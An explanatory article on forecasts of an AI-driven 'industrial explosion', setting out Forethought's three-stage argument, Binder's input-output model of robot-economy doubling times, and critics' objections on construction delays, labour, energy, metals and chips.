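Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' factory business, says factories are now 30 to 40 percent automated and AI could raise that to 70 to 80 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026). If he means the share of tasks that machines do, people's share would fall from about 65 percent to 25 percent, and the same staff could run 2.6 times as much production. A manufacturer would still have to buy the extra machines.

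### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought argues in an essay that AI could eventually remove the need for factory workers, and that robots would then build more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone while a model watches and gives advice, and other models plan the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates that each worker could become about twice as productive and that better-run companies could triple output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X".

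The tripling looks too high. In the essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output than an average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of such differences come from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. On those figures, running plants better would raise output by about 17 percent, and the total for the first stage would be less than fivefold. Doubling the number of workers also could not double output in a factory that was short of machines or parts. One critic thinks Forethought's estimate is too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average.

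In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. A network of mines, power stations and factories would together make everything needed for another such network, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought's first estimate of the speed of this growth is based on comparing the value American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The ratio is about one to two, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.

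A second estimate starts from one humanoid robot. If it costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. But the number of robots can't double in five months if their factories take a year or more to build, so Forethought lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years, before allowing for cheaper labour. Both results are much faster than the last doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

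The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build almost anything. Small animals can reproduce quickly: fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought therefore thinks tiny machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This stage is much more speculative, because nobody knows how to build a machine that has a fruit fly's abilities and can also help rebuild an industrial economy.

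Forethought expects this to start later than rapid progress in software, because physical work is more varied than office work and there is far less recorded data to learn from. It would also go more slowly, since AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do the same. Manufacturers would also need years to make the first few million robots.

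### Binder's input-output method

Binder uses government statistics to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from which industries. Statisticians turn the answers into input-output tables, which show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a few percentage points.

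Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, at a competitive cost, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Each industry's output then has four uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out equipment, some becomes new equipment, and people consume the rest. If people consumed nothing, an economy with a single industry would grow at this rate:

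growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − wear) ÷ equipment needed

If each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment in place, 40 cents is left to reinvest in more equipment. Reinvesting all of it gives a growth rate of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8 a year. Output then doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 years, or about ten months.

With about 400 industries, the equation becomes:

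(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x is the output of each industry, A is the inputs they use up, D is the wear on their equipment, B is the equipment they need, and I is one dollar of each industry's own output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, g, at which all the industries can expand together, and the mix of industries that allows it. In Binder's result, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17 percent of output and construction from 4.7 to nearly 20 percent. Restaurants and hairdressers drop out of the calculation because factories don't need them.

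*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts by assuming labour is free, then adds one cost at a time. The figures below are its growth rates converted to months per doubling.

| Costs included | Current factory hours | Wartime hours | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| + robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| + dearer mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| + construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
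| + people consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

"Wartime hours" means running plants day and night with normal breaks for maintenance. Binder expects robot factories to run somewhere between wartime hours and nonstop, which is the basis for the estimate that output could double about once a year. Similar calculations for 18 rich countries mostly give doubling times of one to two years. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China but expects production there to grow somewhat faster, because it uses more labour and less equipment.

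In the August essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the series, however, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, at wartime hours and before the other costs are included. Growth would still be very fast, but the slowdown is large, and it matters because nobody yet sells a robot that can replace any manual worker for $30,000.

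An economy couldn't start growing at this rate immediately, because today's industry makes a lot of consumer goods and few of the machine tools that robot factories need. Binder calculates that electricity production would take about four years to double and then another two to double again. It would grow slowly at first because the industry is already big and power stations need a lot of equipment. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than most of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030.

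### The value of a head start

Binder concludes that a two-year lead in such an economy means four times the production. This follows from a simple formula for two countries that start from the same size and grow equally fast:

production ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start is producing four times as much as its rival when the rival starts. Both then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at four while the absolute gap widens.

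| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Even a short lead in software could therefore become a lasting lead in production. If a rival copies the leader's AI after six months, and both countries double their output every year, the leader will still have 1.4 times as many factories as the rival.

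The effect is much weaker in the first years. On Binder's timetable for electricity, a country with a two-year lead would have only twice its rival's supply six years after it started, because it would have quadrupled its supply while its rival had doubled its own.

The starting size also matters. If the rival began with three times as much industry, a fourfold gain would leave the leader only a third ahead. China has more industry and builds faster, so it could start later than the United States and still keep up.

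A country can also lose its lead by consuming more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two equal countries that could each grow at 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production of the second after two years.

An army whose rival builds four times as many machines would need four times the rival's success rate from its one-way drones to keep up. Reusable machines fighting under Lanchester's square law would each have to be 16 times as effective as the rival's.

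### Delays in construction

Critics of these estimates often start with the time it takes to build things. A half-finished factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more growth it misses by waiting. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a single industry whose new equipment starts work only after a delay:

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

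An economy that would grow at 0.8 a year without delays would double every ten months. A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time to 14 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With the two-year delay, doubling the machines' productivity raises the growth rate by only 44 percent.

The average delay is shorter than the construction time because builders use materials gradually. Steel that arrives in the last week of a two-year project waits only a week. Binder therefore counts about half the construction time as the delay. In the full model with wartime hours, construction time makes surprisingly little difference. Production can double about every 12 months if factories take six months to build, and about every 14 months if they take two years. This comparison doesn't account for mining and energy becoming more expensive.

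Some projects take much longer to build than a factory. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one critic points out that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then over four more years for planning, permits and construction. Forethought replies that companies can start many mines at once. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, each round of construction has to add enough mines for eight times as many robots. That works in principle, but investors would have to pay for the mines years before they were needed. Large missiles would also be slow to produce, because propellants and motors need lengthy tests whether humans or AI do the work.

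### People, rules and buyers

Some tasks may still need people after AI has taken over the rest. Binder answers that if people have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 can do the remaining one. If production doubles every year, that growth takes a little over four years, and by then AI may be able to do the last task too.

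How much output could grow depends heavily on the share of tasks that people still have to do. If that share were one in three, output could only triple, which would take about 19 months. The workers freed from other tasks would also need the right skills and have to live near the remaining work. Forethought thinks AI could direct untrained people through unfamiliar jobs, which is plausible for plugging in cables but less so for repairing a high-voltage line.

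Governments might also forbid or delay robot factories. Binder expects at least one government to allow them, because its country would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. This is a reasonable argument that regulation couldn't stop the growth everywhere. But a country that spent two years on permits would give its rivals the two-year lead that Binder considers valuable.

Another objection is that people wouldn't want so many goods. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that countries in an arms race can use almost unlimited production. This is a fair answer for weapons, although a government would still have to persuade its citizens to go without most of the gains. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Forethought's estimates assume that they consume none of it, and Davidson and Hadshar accept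 that the number of robots would take five times as long to double if people kept consuming their current share. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

### Energy, metals and chips

Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of factories and equipment by current methods would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. With wartime hours and no delays, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries could double in about 18 months, and one powered by nuclear plants in about 17. The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough.

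Today's solar panels need one to four years to generate the energy it takes to make another panel. A critic in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* concludes that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less than a year. That limit is slightly too strict, because the first new panels can help power the production of the rest. If all their energy went into making more panels, panels that take one year to generate that energy could double in number in about eight months, and those that take four years could do so in nearly three years. But the economy also needs energy for everything else, so solar power could well make growth slower than Binder's estimate.

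Metals seem less of a problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Copper is the main concern. The average ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent now. In an economy ten times as large, miners would dig ore that is about 0.15 percent copper, close to the grade at which extraction becomes far more expensive. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is plentiful, although this would make motors about 30 percent larger.

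Drones and robots also depend on dysprosium, a rare metal that helps permanent magnets keep working when they get hot. It comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Magnets made without rare metals store only about a tenth as much energy for their size, so motors that used them would be much heavier or weaker. This would be a serious problem for an FPV drone, though a minor one for a factory conveyor.

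Chips are harder to judge. Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chips would be the main bottleneck, since chip plants are complex and their equipment takes a long time to make. Binder doubts it, because chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but says he hasn't studied the question in detail. Even a small input can stop production if nothing can replace it, and the 2026 shortage of memory chips suggests that chips could limit growth in this way.

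### Estimates that may be too slow

Other critics think these estimates are too cautious. Binder partly agrees, and in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. A factory without people needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Cheap machines that wear out early also make sense in a fast-growing economy, because a machine built to last 30 years would do most of its work after it had become a tiny part of total capacity.

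Older production methods could also make production grow faster. Since 1947, American companies have replaced workers with equipment, which makes each worker more productive but means they have to build more equipment before they can expand. Binder finds that the highest possible growth rate has more than halved as a result. If robot labour is almost free, an old steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery could be a better design than a modern one with five. However, some of the goods in Binder's 1947 data have changed too much for a fair comparison.

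A reader of the series proposed making the whole factory smaller. Most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so the reader estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and a miniature economy would eventually have to produce full-sized machines to be useful.

The main disagreement is about how quickly AI would learn to make robots cheaper. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one critic argues that Wright's law describes human engineers, and that a much more intelligent AI would save more with every doubling of cumulative production. Forethought's reply is that such an AI might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would cause a single drop in costs, which would then fall at the old rate. The critic then compares human engineers to ten-year-olds trying to build robots,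 who might never get the price below a certain level however many they made.

Forethought's side concedes that people may reach such a limit before AI does. But even a tenfold gain in learning would shorten the timetable only modestly. Suppose human engineers would have to build 100 billion robots before the number could double every month, while AI would have to build only 10 billion. Using AI would then save a little over three doublings, or about three years if the number of robots doubles once a year, and factories would still have to make the first 10 billion.
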